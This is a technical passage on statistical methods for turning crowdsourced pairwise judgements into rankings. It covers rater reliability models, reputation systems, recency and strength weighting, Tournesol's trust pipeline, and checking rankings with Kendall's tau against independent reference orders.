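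They measured predictions by the AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. A coin toss scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.758 for the maximum-likelihood fit with rater reliabilities and 0.750 for the same fit without them. The gain is about as large as the ±0.007 uncertainty they report for each figure. Even if it is real, it is small, perhaps because people who cast 50 or more votes are mostly conscientious.

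The effects were larger with simulated bad annotators. Liu and colleagues altered the votes of up to half the annotators by reversing every win, turning every vote into a tie, using a strategy they call random, or mixing these. Turning every vote into a tie hardly affected any method's ranking. With the other alterations, am-ELO's ranking disagreed with the original about 30% as much as the other methods' rankings did. Classifying everyone with a negative reliability as a bad annotator gave an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 90%.

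These bad annotators were easier to catch than real ones would be. The "random" strategy replaces each win with either a tie or a win for the other item, with equal probability. The original winner never wins, so the votes are biased against it and produce a negative reliability. A rater who really chose at random would have a reliability near zero, which is harder to distinguish from that of an honest rater with little data.

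### When more data makes a ranking confidently wrong

Ignoring differences between raters can cause an error that more data will not remove. Suppose item X is truly 347 points better than item W, and item Y is 174 points better than W. The raters who compare X with W all happen to guess half the time, while those who compare Y with W are all reliable. X then wins 69% of its judgements and Y wins 73%, so a plain fit puts Y 34 points ahead of X, although X is really 174 points ahead. With 100 judgements of each pair, the standard error of the estimated gap between X and Y is 54 points, so the analyst would be unsure which is better. With 10,000 of each, it falls to about 5 points, and the analyst would be almost certain of the wrong order.

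Xu and colleagues warn that more data can make a ranking "more confidently wrong" in this way. They simulated judges with different sensitivities and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the scores. When the model included judge reliabilities, about 95% of the intervals contained the true score. When it didn't, fewer did, and the proportion fell further as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates.

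This result concerns the scores more than the order. Xu and colleagues assigned judges and pairs at random, so every item faced the same mix of judges and opponents. With enough data from such a design, a plain fit ranks the items correctly as long as no judge systematically prefers the worse item, but it gets the gaps between scores wrong, along with any interval for a score. The order can also be wrong when different raters judge different items, as with X and Y. Assigning pairs to raters at random is an easy way to guard against this, even if the analyst never estimates reliability. Fitting reliabilities would not fix the problem for X if its raters judged nothing else, because the analyst could not tell from the data whether they were guessing or X was only slightly better than W.

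### Raters with a position habit

Some raters are careless in a predictable way. People who compare two items on a screen tend to favour the left or first one, and someone in a hurry may choose it every time. A guessing model treats such a rater's votes as random. But if a rater who nearly always chooses the item on the left chooses the one on the right, that vote was probably deliberate.

FactorBT, by Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, uses this information by replacing the coin toss with a habit. With L(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) as before, the chance that a rater picks i is

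q × L(s_i − s_j) + (1 − q) × L(r × x)

where x is 1 if item i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and r is the strength of the rater's pull to the left. The model can include other irrelevant features in the same way, such as background design. If r is zero, L(0) is 1/2 and the formula is BBQ's.

A rater with q = 0.5 and r = 3 picks the left item 95% of the time when not really judging. If the two items are equal, the chance that this rater's vote was genuine is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.476) = 0.34 for a left vote and 0.25/(0.25 + 0.024) = 0.91 for a right vote. A guessing model would put the chance at 0.5 for both.

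Bugakova and colleagues tested FactorBT on comparisons of how difficult text passages are to read, adding simulated raters who always chose the first passage. Only FactorBT stayed stable as the number of simulated raters grew to match the 624 real ones. It was also the most accurate without the simulated raters, which suggests that the real raters had some position bias. Shejole and colleagues later found Crowd-BT slightly ahead of FactorBT on a version of the same data.

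FactorBT also had trouble when raters had more than one habit. In a comparison of two search engines, Bugakova and colleagues added some raters who always chose the left page and others who always chose the Russian search engine Yandex. Crowd-BT was then the steadier method, although it doesn't model habits. The researchers had no explanation for this and called for further study.

Some raters favour the item on one side, and randomly swapping the sides prevents most of the harm. If a new AI model always appears on the left, its score will include the raters' preference for that side. With random sides, the same preference favours each item equally often, so it only adds noise and shrinks the gaps between scores. If the analyst has recorded which item was on which side, FactorBT can then recover some of the information that the preference hides.

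## Keeping a reputation for each rater

Analysts normally fit a new reliability model to each set of judgements. If someone judges 20 pairs in each of five projects, this produces five poor estimates of that person's reliability. Carrying the estimate from project to project pools all 100 judgements. It also lets the analyst base this month's weights on last month's record, so that the same judgements don't set both the ranking and the raters' weights.

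A reputation is a stored estimate of a rater's reliability. It needs a starting value for new raters and a rule for updating it, and it must be able to fall when a good rater becomes careless. Storing it can also change how people judge if the system rewards agreement with others, since raters then have a reason to guess what the others will say.

### Updating from right and wrong answers

The simplest rule counts how many questions a rater gets right and wrong when the analyst already knows the answers. Each new rater starts with some notional answers, and their reputation is the share of correct answers among the notional and real ones combined.

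Suppose every rater starts with a record of 8 right and 2 wrong, which gives a reputation of 0.80. A rater who then gets 5 of 10 known-answer questions right has 13 right and 7 wrong, so their reputation falls to 13/20 = 0.65. This is equivalent to describing the rater's unknown accuracy with a Beta distribution, which the ten answers change from Beta(8, 2) to Beta(13, 7). The new distribution has a standard deviation of 0.10, so 0.65 is a rough estimate. With 130 right and 70 wrong, the standard deviation would be 0.03.

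Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed this method for online trading in *The Beta Reputation System*. New traders start with one notional good outcome and one bad one, which gives them a neutral score of 0.5. They reach 0.80 after seven good transactions and one bad one. Starting every rater with 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones therefore gives new raters a record that a trader would have to earn.

The share of right answers is a poor weight, because a rater who clicks at random gets half of them right. If a careful rater would always answer these questions correctly, the reliability q from the BBQ model is 2 × reputation − 1. When reputation falls from 0.80 to 0.65 in the example, q falls twice as much, from 0.60 to 0.30.

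Plain counts also make an established reputation slow to fall. Suppose a rater gets 190 of 200 questions right and then starts guessing, with 25 right in the next 50. The reputation falls only from 0.94 to 0.86. To fix this, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new answer. With a factor of 0.98, applied only to real answers, the same 50 guesses lower the reputation from 0.92 to 0.69. However, the record then never holds more than about 50 answers' worth of evidence.

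### Sources of evidence about a rater

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer questions | Carelessness and factual mistakes | Skill on questions with no known answer |
| Agreement with an expert | Mistakes on the real task | The expert's own errors and tastes |
| Self-consistency on repeated pairs | Random clicking | Mistakes that a rater makes every time |
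| Agreement with other raters | Unusual judgements | Whether the majority is right |
| Vouching by trusted users | Whether a trusted person backs the rater | How well the rater judges |

Checking raters against experts is common but needs a lot of data when preferences are close. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared it with showing raters some pairs twice. They use the same guessing model as BBQ, so the chances of agreement are

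with an expert: 1/2 + q × c/2
with oneself: 1/2 + q × (1 − δ)/2

Here c measures how clearly the expert and careful raters prefer the same items, and δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater changes their answer the second time.

Suppose careful raters split 70–30 on every pair, the expert always picks the majority's choice (so c is 0.4), and careful raters change 10% of their answers when they see a pair again. A fully careful rater agrees with the expert 70% of the time and with their own earlier answers 90% of the time. For a rater who guesses on a fifth of pairs, these figures are 66% and 82%. Estimating q with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 560 expert checks but only about 90 repeated pairs.

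In the paper's calculations on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test given the true preference probabilities would need 100 to 500 checked judgements per rater. On the fourth, where most preferences were clear, far fewer were enough. As Liu, Wang and colleagues note, a company that can afford hundreds of expert checks per rater could have the experts do the judging. However, the advantage they report for self-consistency rests on assumed values of δ, not on an experiment in which people judged pairs twice. Consistency is also only evidence of care, not proof, because a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

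The same checks can also set pay. In the model, a company can either pay in proportion to measured quality or pay a single bonus for measured quality above a threshold. Both schemes fall short of what the company could achieve if it saw quality directly. Raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its original size with proportional pay, and to a little under half with a bonus.

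Vouching is most useful before a rater has any record, and Tournesol's trust scores partly depend on it. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reporter's reputation. Under their formula, eight good reports about a newcomer count as 5.1 if they come from someone with 18 good reports and no bad ones. They count as 3.7 if they pass through a second person with the same record, so long chains of vouching add little.

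### Raters who disagree with the majority

The main objection to a reputation based on agreement is that, like a fitted reliability, it gives less weight to raters who are right when most others are wrong. Suppose the longer answer is always wrong, but seven of ten raters always prefer it, while the other three check the facts and choose the shorter one. With equal weights, the longer answers lead by 147 points. Now suppose each rater's weight is a reputation that starts at 0.80, rises when they agree with the majority and falls when they don't. After ten pairs the seven have reputations of 0.90 and the three have 0.40, and the lead is 288 points. After 40 pairs it is 458 points, although no rater has changed their mind.

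One remedy is to base reputations only on questions with known answers. If the three raters who prefer the accurate answers get all ten factual questions right and the seven who prefer the longer answers get five each, their reputations become 0.90 and 0.65. Converting these to q gives weights of 0.80 and 0.30, which put the accurate answers 23 points ahead. With the unconverted reputations as weights, the longer answers would still lead by 91 points. The remedy works only if the test questions require the same skill as the real ones.

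Keeping a reputation for each rater doesn't help with differences in taste, where there is no correct answer to test raters against. Someone who prefers short answers isn't making a mistake, and lowering their weight only makes the ranking represent fewer people. Reward models raise the same issue of whose preferences to follow.

Saúde, Ramos and colleagues (2017) object in *Robust Reputation-Based Ranking on Multipartite Rating Networks* that earlier systems force everyone towards the average. In the systems they build on, a user loses reputation in proportion to the average distance between their star ratings and the items' weighted averages. They keep this rule but first group users with similar ratings, then calculate reputations and rankings within each group. A user who disagrees with the majority then loses reputation only for disagreeing with like-minded users. However, finding the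 groups requires users to have rated many of the same items, and their dataset of Amazon video ratings has only about seven ratings per user.

Pooled pairwise data can hide such groups. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) points out that two differently divided populations can produce identical results on every pair. For example, if half the raters rank three items a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a, every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 in a second population where all six possible orders are equally common. But b is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of people in the second. Recording who made each judgement can distinguish the two, because everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c in the first population, but only a third of them do in the second.

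### A separate ranking for each person

The extreme form of grouping gives every rater their own ranking. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried this with the early Chatbot Arena votes also used to test am-ELO. Of the 13,383 users, they kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times, ranked the models separately for each, and compared each ranking with the overall one. They included only models that the user had judged.

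With Elo ratings, the average rank correlation was 0.43, and correlations for individual users ranged from −0.32 to 0.90. With a Bradley-Terry fit, the average was only 0.04, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading for most users.

Much of this gap may be noise. The users averaged 59 queries across 20 models, so each model appeared about six times per user. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 120 points, then even if all users had identical tastes, their personal rankings would correlate only about 0.6 with the true ranking, or about 0.5 for a user with 25 votes. Elo's 0.43 is not far below that. The Bradley-Terry result is more likely to come from unstable fits than from differences in taste, because both methods estimate the same scores from the same votes, and fits to so few votes often include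 unbeaten models.

The paper's confidence interval for the average correlation, 0.39 to 0.48 for Elo, doesn't address this. A better check would split each user's votes in half and test whether one half predicts the other better than the overall ranking does.

Some evidence suggests real differences between users. A model that used the topics and style of a person's queries predicted that person's Elo ratings with an average error of 0.450, against 0.688 when the average user's ratings served as the prediction. But the test group had only 18 people, and the researchers chose the model's design by its performance on those same 18, which makes the result look better than it is.

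### Leaving items unranked

An analyst can also decline to rank items on which raters disagree. Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, sort items into tiers and compare only items in different tiers. The analyst sets a dissent limit, the largest share of raters that any comparison may overrule. The method then works as follows:

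1. For each pair, count the raters who consider item i at least as good as item j. If their share exceeds the limit, draw an arrow from i to j, which forbids placing j above i.
2. Put items in the same tier if the arrows connect them in a loop.
3. Order the tiers along the remaining arrows.

If three of five raters prefer A to B and all five prefer both to C, a limit of zero leaves A and B tied above C. A limit of 40% puts A first, because ranking A above B overrules only two of the five raters.

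On five datasets, the highest limit below 50% produced a single winner in four and a complete order in only one, a survey of 5,000 people about ten kinds of sushi. That order needed a limit of 48%, so it contradicts the preferences of nearly half the people on at least one pair. With five rankings of 20 law schools, the method left 4% of pairs unranked, including Yale and Stanford at the top. With five rankings of 175 computer science departments, it left 95.5% unranked. Dropping or flipping 10% of the preferences never reversed a comparison between tiers, but it reversed up to 46% of the law school comparisons made by one standard method. This stability comes partly from the design, since tiers can merge instead of changing places.

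Kadekodi and colleagues also used the method to label 350 chatbot conversations as toxic or harmless, based on the opinions of five people. The labels differed from their opinions 28.2% of the time on average, against 37.8% for majority vote. (These figures average each person's error rates for toxic and harmless conversations.) A classifier trained on the selective labels had an error of 39.9% on 118 other people, against 44.5% with labels from the Borda count, a traditional voting rule. Some of the advantage over majority vote may come from finer labels, because tiers can express degrees of toxicity, which a majority vote can't.

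The method needs most raters to judge most pairs. It treats a missing judgement as indifference, which counts in both directions, so sparse data can put every item in one tier. A public website where visitors vote a few times each would probably get no ranking.

### Fortytwo's reputation formula

A recent system combines several of these ideas, with AI models as its raters. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network in which many AI models answer the same question and then compare one another's answers. A new model must first pass tests with known answers. After each round, the network updates two moving averages:

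judging score = β × old score + (1 − β) × share of its comparisons that match the final ranking
answering score = β × old score + (1 − β) × (1 if its answer won, otherwise 0)

A model's reputation is α × judging score + (1 − α) × answering score, and it weights the model's comparisons in a Bradley-Terry fit. After each round, the judging score becomes β × old score + (1 − β) × agreement rate, so with β at 0.9, a score of 0.80 falls to 0.78 after a round with 60% agreement. The network also caps reputations and shrinks those of inactive models. If a model's reputation falls too low, the network resets it to zero and retests the model.

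The paper describes the agreement measure as Kendall's tau, but the formula computes the share of matching pairs. A model that chooses at random therefore scores about 0.5 instead of 0. The answering score also gives good answerers more influence as judges, whether or not they judge well.

Larin and colleagues, who work on the network, tested the weighting on 198 graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 84.9% with it and 83.2% without. The gain is about three questions and could be chance, since the paper elsewhere reports 85.9% for the full system on the same benchmark. The full system beat majority voting by much more, 85.9% to 68.7%, but that comparison is between whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. Since every question has a correct answer, the test also can't show how the formula would treat raters with different tastes. The formula's judging score depends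 on agreement with the final ranking, so the objection about dissenters applies in full.

### Concentrated influence, new tasks and new accounts

Weighting raters by reputation can let a few people largely determine a ranking. If 20 raters make equally many judgements but one has a weight of 10 and the others 1, the effective number of raters, calculated with the effective sample size formula, is only 7. Capping the weight at 3 raises it to 17. A rater with an ordinary weight can also dominate by judging far more pairs than anyone else.

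A good record on one task may also be a poor guide to performance on another. Jøsang and Ismail describe reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in, and mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, two of whom had good ratings. Their method of discounting reports also carries a record over from one task to another, since it treats people who behaved well as traders as trustworthy witnesses. With raters, the problem usually involves no deceit. For example, someone who is excellent at spotting grammar mistakes may know nothing about medicine.

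Keeping a separate reputation for each type of task solves this, and a rater's record on one type can still serve as a starting value for another if it is given little weight. Suppose a rater got 90 of 100 grammar questions right and then gets 5 of 10 medical questions right. Adding the two records gives a medical reputation of 95/110, or 0.86. Scaling the grammar record down to 9 of 10 before adding gives 14/20, or 0.70.

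Some people will try to manipulate the votes, and a reputation system can make this harder but not impossible. New accounts are a problem if they start with too much trust. If they start at 0.80, a rater whose reputation has fallen to 0.65 can return to 0.80 by registering again. Starting everyone at a neutral 0.5, as if they had given one right answer and one wrong one, removes most of the benefit of a new account. It also underrates honest newcomers, but a short test largely corrects this, because a newcomer who gets ten out of ten rises to 0.92.

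## Applying the three adjustments together

An analyst who knows the date, the preference strength and the rater for every judgement can multiply the three weights into one. For the ten judgements of A and B, take a half-life of 6 months, strengths of 1 to 3, and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 for R1, R2 and R3:

| Judgement | Winner | Date | Strength | Rater | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 |
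| 2 | A | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 3 | A | 0.25 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 4 | A | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 6 | A | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.600 |
| 7 | B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 8 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 9 | B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 10 | B | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.400 |

A's weighted wins total 2.60 and B's total 2.15, so A leads by 400 log10(2.60/2.15) = 33 points, with a standard error of about 130 points. Judgements 5 and 8, both new and both made by R1, make up 42% of the total weight and cancel each other out.

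With three adjustments there are eight possible combinations, counting the plain fit:

| Weights used | A's total | B's total | A's lead | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.00 | 70 | 10.0 |
| Date | 3.00 | 3.25 | −14 | 7.4 |
| Strength | 10.00 | 6.00 | 89 | 8.0 |
| Rater | 4.20 | 2.20 | 112 | 8.1 |
| Date and strength | 5.50 | 4.50 | 35 | 5.9 |
| Date and rater | 1.95 | 1.83 | 12 | 5.7 |
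| Strength and rater | 5.60 | 2.90 | 114 | 8.7 |
| All three | 2.60 | 2.15 | 33 | 7.2 |

The choice of weights changes the leader, since B comes first when the judgements are weighted only by date. The plain fit gives a lead of 70 points, with a standard error of about 112. No choice of weights moves the lead by more than 84 points, which is less than that standard error, so ten judgements are too few to show which choice is right.

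The effect of each adjustment also depends on which others the fit already includes. Adding strength raises A's lead by 49 points if the fit already uses dates, but by only 2 if it already uses rater weights. Adding rater weights raises the lead by 42 points on their own, but lowers it by 2 if the fit already uses dates and strength. It therefore makes little sense to ask how many points of the final lead are due to strength.

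Adding an adjustment can even raise the effective sample size by making the weights more equal, though more equal weights are not necessarily better. When judgements are weighted only by date and strength, R3's two recent judgements hold half of the total weight. R3's low rater weight cuts that share to about a fifth, which raises the effective sample size from 5.9 to 7.2.

### Why multiplying is only a convenience

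Multiplying the weights for date, strength of preference and rater reliability assumes that each reduces a judgement's value by the same proportion whatever the other two are, and there is no particular reason to expect this. For example, if an old judgement by R1 is worth a quarter of a new one by R1, then an old judgement by R3 must also be worth a quarter of a new one by R3, whether the preferences are strong or slight.

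In fuller models, the date determines which period's scores a judgement is evidence about, strength of preference is part of the outcome the model predicts, and the rater's reliability determines how closely that outcome follows the scores. One model could include all three, but it would be large. With 20 items, 12 monthly periods and 50 raters who each have a reliability and two thresholds, it would have 240 scores and 150 rater parameters, compared with 20 scores in the plain fit.

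Multiplying the weights avoids all this and is easy to explain, but the ranges of the weights, which the analyst often sets by hand, determine which adjustment dominates. In the example, an old, slight preference from R3 would have a weight of 0.05, and a new, strong one from R1 would have a weight of 3, which is 60 times as much, a ratio few analysts would defend if asked.

### How the adjustments interfere

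R3's rater weight of 0.2 is meant to make each of R3's judgements count a fifth as much as one of R1's. Because R3's average strength is 2.5 and R1's is 1, R3's judgements count half as much on average, before weighting by date. Similarly, a rater who always answers "strong" triples their own influence. Dividing each rater's strengths by that rater's average restores the intended ratio. When all three weights are multiplied together, this raises A's lead from 33 points to 42 and lowers the effective sample size to 5.5.

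Raters who receive easy pairs can gain weight twice, once for reliability and once for strength of preference. Suppose two raters are equally careful. One gets obvious pairs, agrees with the consensus 90% of the time and usually answers "strong". The other gets close pairs, agrees 60% of the time and usually answers "slight". If the analyst converts agreement to a weight as 2 × agreement − 1, the raters get 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying by strengths of 3 and 1 gives 2.4 and 0.2, so the first rater has twelve times the influence of the second, whose judgements separate the close contenders. Assigning pairs at random prevents most of this imbalance.

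The date and reliability adjustments interfere when items change. Suppose A won 240 of 300 judgements a year ago, and B has won 80 of the 100 judgements since, all made by new raters. Overall, A has 65% of the wins, so a fit that ignores dates puts A first. The new raters agree with that ranking only 20% of the time, so they look worse than random. A reliability model would discount or even reverse their votes, which are the only evidence that anything has changed. Recency weighting can't restore votes whose rater weight is close to zero. The analyst should compare each rater with scores from the same period.

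A rater whose standards have changed can look unreliable for a similar reason. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a set of slides on the human preference data used to train AI systems, warns that preferences drift both during and after labelling. Suppose a rater repeats 90% of their choices when they see a pair again the same week, but over the past year has come to prefer short answers, which reverses their choice on half of all pairs. If they judged last year's pairs again, they would repeat 90% of their choices on one half and 10% on the other. That averages 50%, the same as for someone clicking at random. Repeats meant to measure care should therefore follow within days or weeks.

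Recency weighting also favours new raters, whose reliability the analyst knows least about. With a half-life of 6 months, a veteran's 100 judgements spread evenly over three years have a total weight of about 24, while a newcomer's 100 judgements from the past month have a total weight of about 94. Even if the veteran has a well-tested reliability of 0.9 and the newcomer a starting value of 0.6, the newcomer has 2.7 times the influence. Capping each rater's total weight limits this, as does testing newcomers early with known-answer questions.

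A stored reputation may not fit the judgements it weights, because it can come from a different task or from an earlier or later period. If a rater was careful last year and is careless now, applying today's low reputation to last year's votes discounts good data. Saving a date with each reputation lets the analyst match it to judgements from the same period.

### An order of work

Because the adjustments interact, it is better to start from the plain fit and test each one separately than to apply all three at once and try to interpret the result.

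1. Fit the scores without weights, and resample whole raters to measure the uncertainty of each gap.
2. If the items may have changed, add recency weighting alone, with a half-life chosen by how well it predicts later judgements.
3. Go back to the plain fit. Divide each rater's strengths by that rater's average, cap extreme values, and only then pool the raters and add strength.
4. Go back again and add rater weights alone, based on known-answer questions or on agreement with scores from the same period.
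5. Combine the adjustments that improved predictions by themselves. Then remove each one from the combined fit in turn, and leave out any that no longer helps.

At every step the analyst should record which items changed rank, how many points their gaps moved, and the effective sample size for each item. To see whether a change is larger than noise, the analyst can refit the versions before and after the adjustment on every resample and record the difference. This is more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because both fits use the same judgements and much of their error cancels.

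Analysts should fix the rules for accepting an adjustment before anyone sees which items it favours. In the example, someone who wanted B to win could find one combination out of eight that puts B first and defend it with a plausible argument about old data.

### Tournesol's alternative to multiplying

Tournesol, the volunteer site for comparing videos, combines graded comparisons with voting rights that depend on trust. Its software, Solidago, first turns each person's comparisons into individual scores and applies trust only later, when it combines those scores across people, so it doesn't multiply strength of preference by a rater weight. Tournesol's *Pipeline*, part of the current documentation, lists six stages: trust, individual scores, voting rights, rescaling, aggregation and a final conversion of the scores.

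**Trust.** Some accounts start with trust, for example because they have an email address from a trusted domain. Others can receive it from users who vouch for them. Tournesol's *Trust propagation* describes the method as a more robust version of PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. With the default settings, the calculation repeats this update until the values settle:

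trust of u = min(1, starting trust of u + 0.8 × sum over u's vouchers v of trust of v × vouch / (5 + total vouches by v))

The starting trust is 0.8 for a pre-trusted account and 0 for any other. If a user with a trust of 0.8 vouches fully for one newcomer, the newcomer gets 0.8 × 0.8/6 = 0.11. If the same user vouches for five people, each gets 0.064. The 5 in the formula stands for an imaginary recipient who takes part of everyone's vouching, so backing one more person takes little from those already backed. If about eight users with a trust of 0.8 each vouch only for the same newcomer, the newcomer gets as much trust as a pre-trusted account. A thousand fake accounts that vouch only for one another stay at zero because they have no trust to pass on.

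**Individual scores.** People compare two videos with a slider. *Tournesol* (2021), a paper on the site's early design, converts the slider's position from 0–100 to a number r between −1 and 1, and treats each quality criterion separately. At that time, one calculation estimated the individual and the overall scores together. The current software fits each person separately with a generalised Bradley-Terry model. If d is the difference between a person's scores for two videos, the probability density of a slider reading r is proportional to exp(r × d), which gives an average reading of

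average r = 1/tanh(d) − 1/d

A score difference d of 1 gives an average slider reading of 0.31, and a difference of 3 gives 0.67. If the slider had only its two end positions, the model would be an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 2d.

A prior with a standard deviation of 7 keeps the scores finite. With only one comparison, a slider halfway to one end puts the two videos 1.7 apart, and a slider at the end puts them 9.9 apart. People who favour the ends of the slider therefore produce much more widely spread scores than people who stay near the middle.

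**Voting rights.** Each user gets a voting right for each video they have judged, based on their trust. To give people with little trust some say, the software lets the total voting rights on a video exceed its raters' total trust by up to 2 votes plus a tenth of that trust. Suppose 30 users with a trust of 0.8 and 40 with none judge a video publicly. The total trust is 24 and the limit is 4.4 votes, so each of the 40 gets 0.11 of a vote. If 4,000 fake accounts replaced those 40 users, they would still share 4.4 votes. Judging a video privately halves the user's voting right for it.

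**Rescaling.** Before combining individual scores, the software puts them on a common scale by comparing how raters scored the videos they share, a method based on *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022). If one person puts two shared videos 2 points apart and another puts them 6 apart, the second person's scale is probably about three times as wide. The default settings use at most 100 active raters as the reference for everyone else. Adjusting each person's scores separately would not make them comparable. Suppose everyone agrees that videos a, b, c and d rank in that order, but one person scores only a and b, and another only c and d. Setting each person's average to zero gives c the same score as a and puts c above b.

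To combine the rescaled scores for each video, the software takes their weighted 20% quantile, roughly the value that four fifths of the scores, weighted by voting rights, meet or exceed. This favours videos that few people dislike. Suppose 1,000 people with equal voting rights all give one video a 2, while another gets a 5 from 700 of them and −3 from the other 300. The second video has the higher mean (2.6) and median (5), but its 20% quantile is −3, so the first ranks higher. The calculation also pulls scores towards zero and, by default, lets one person with a full voting right move a result by at most 0.1. A video with three raters therefore can't end up more than 0.3 from zero at this stage. The last stage squeezes the scores into a range with a maximum of 100 without changing their order.

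Separating the stages removes some of the interference that multiplication causes. Someone who always drags the slider to the end gets widely spread scores, but rescaling shrinks them, and the person gains no voting rights. Making a thousand comparisons doesn't increase a person's voting right on any one video either. But trust here depends on who someone is and who vouches for them, so a careless user with a trusted email address has as much influence as a careful one. The benefit is that nobody loses influence for disagreeing with the majority.

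Solidago has no documented use of dates. The pipeline's listed inputs are users, vouches, videos, privacy settings and judgements, and no default stage gives old judgements less weight. Its "decay" setting applies to trust passed on through vouches. This lack of date weighting suits videos, which rarely change after publication, although the claims in them can go out of date. If Tournesol wanted recency weighting, it could apply it within each person's fit. A recent comparison would then count for more than the same person's older ones, without giving newcomers extra weight.

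The published support for this approach is mainly mathematical. Allouah and colleagues prove that with enough voters, their method recovers any preference that all voters share, even if they use the scale differently and each scores only a few items. They also prove that no single voter can move a score by more than a chosen limit. These guarantees matter for a public site that expects fake accounts, but they don't establish that the top-ranked videos are the best. The pipeline documentation also doesn't report how accurate the ranking is with and without graded comparisons, trust or rescaling. Tournesol therefore provides a working design but little evidence that any of the adjustments improves a ranking.

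## Checking a ranking against independent measures of quality

An analyst needs an independent measure of quality to find out whether an adjustment improves a ranking, because neither resampling nor predicting new votes can reveal a bias that all raters share. If all the raters prefer long answers, and the longest answers contain the most mistakes, the ranking will look sound on both tests. Ranking the answers by expert fact-checks, or by the number of mistakes, would give a different order.

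| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling raters | Too few raters or judgements | Any error that the raters share |
| Predicting judgements left out of the fit | Poor settings, such as a half-life that is too short | Any error that the raters share |
| Agreement with experts | Errors that ordinary raters make and experts avoid | Errors that experts also make |
| Agreement with a measured fact | Errors that everyone makes | Kinds of quality that the fact doesn't measure |

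Contradictions among the judgements are another warning sign, and finding them requires no reference ranking. If A wins 70% of judgements against B, and B wins 70% against C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A will win about 84% against C. A result near 50% would mean that a single score per item describes these three poorly. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) measures such contradictions across a whole dataset. It splits the judgements into a part that one set of scores can explain and a remainder made up of ties and cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It also separates cycles of three items from longer ones. A large remainder is a reason to distrust the ranking, but a small one is little evidence that the ranking is right, because raters who all prefer long answers would produce no cycles.

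### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It counts the pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order (c) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (d):

tau = (c − d) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where n is the number of items, so the denominator is the number of pairs. If the reference order is A, B, C, D and the estimated order is A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A random order of four items does at least this well 17% of the time, so a useful test needs many more items.

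The order B, A, C, D also has a tau of 0.67, but it puts the wrong item first. An error at the top lowers tau no more than one at the bottom, and each error lowers it less as the list grows. With 28 items there are 378 pairs, and swapping the top two lowers tau by only 0.005. This is how BBQ could find the best image-compression model far more often than a plain fit while its tau hardly changed. Someone who mainly wants to know the winner should measure how often each method finds it, and choose that measure before looking at the results.

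The size of an error doesn't affect tau either. In a ranking of countries by population, reversing Ethiopia (105 million) and the Philippines (104.9 million) lowers tau as much as reversing any other two neighbours in the ranking, however far apart their populations are. Shejole and colleagues therefore also report a weighted accuracy, which penalises an error more when the two items are further apart.

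Ties in the reference can lower the best possible result. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) describes an experiment on reading difficulty that uses twelve American school grades. With 490 texts spread evenly over the grades, about 8% of pairs would be tied. Those pairs count in the denominator above but never in c or d, so even a perfect ranking would reach only about 0.92.

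### Countries with known populations

Jin and colleagues asked 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two countries has more people. Each person received 16 pairs, drawn at random from the 105 possible pairs of 15 countries. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with the population figures on Wikipedia in March 2019, which did not depend on the raters' opinions. The heterogeneous model in the table estimates how sensitive each rater is to differences between items.

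| Method | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order, of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.752 | 92 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.771 | 93 |
| Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry | 0.790 | 94 |

Modelling the raters corrected at most two pairs. The results also depend on a penalty that pulls the scores together. Jin and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0, 1, 5 and 10, and the table shows each method at its best. At strengths of 5 and 10, the heterogeneous model got the same 92 pairs right as the plain fit, whose result was the same at every strength.

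Even the best method put 11 pairs in the wrong order, although each pair received about 30 judgements on average. Chance could explain some of these errors, especially between countries of nearly equal size. Others probably reflect misconceptions that most raters shared, which weighting raters by agreement cannot correct.

### The difficulty of texts

Jin and colleagues also used an older dataset in which 624 people made 12,728 comparisons of how hard 490 English texts are to read. Here the reference is each text's reading level. Both rater models beat the plain fit at every strength of the penalty:

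| Strength of penalty | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.330 | 0.349 | 0.361 |
| 1 | 0.343 | 0.374 | 0.366 |
| 5 | 0.347 | 0.365 | 0.372 |
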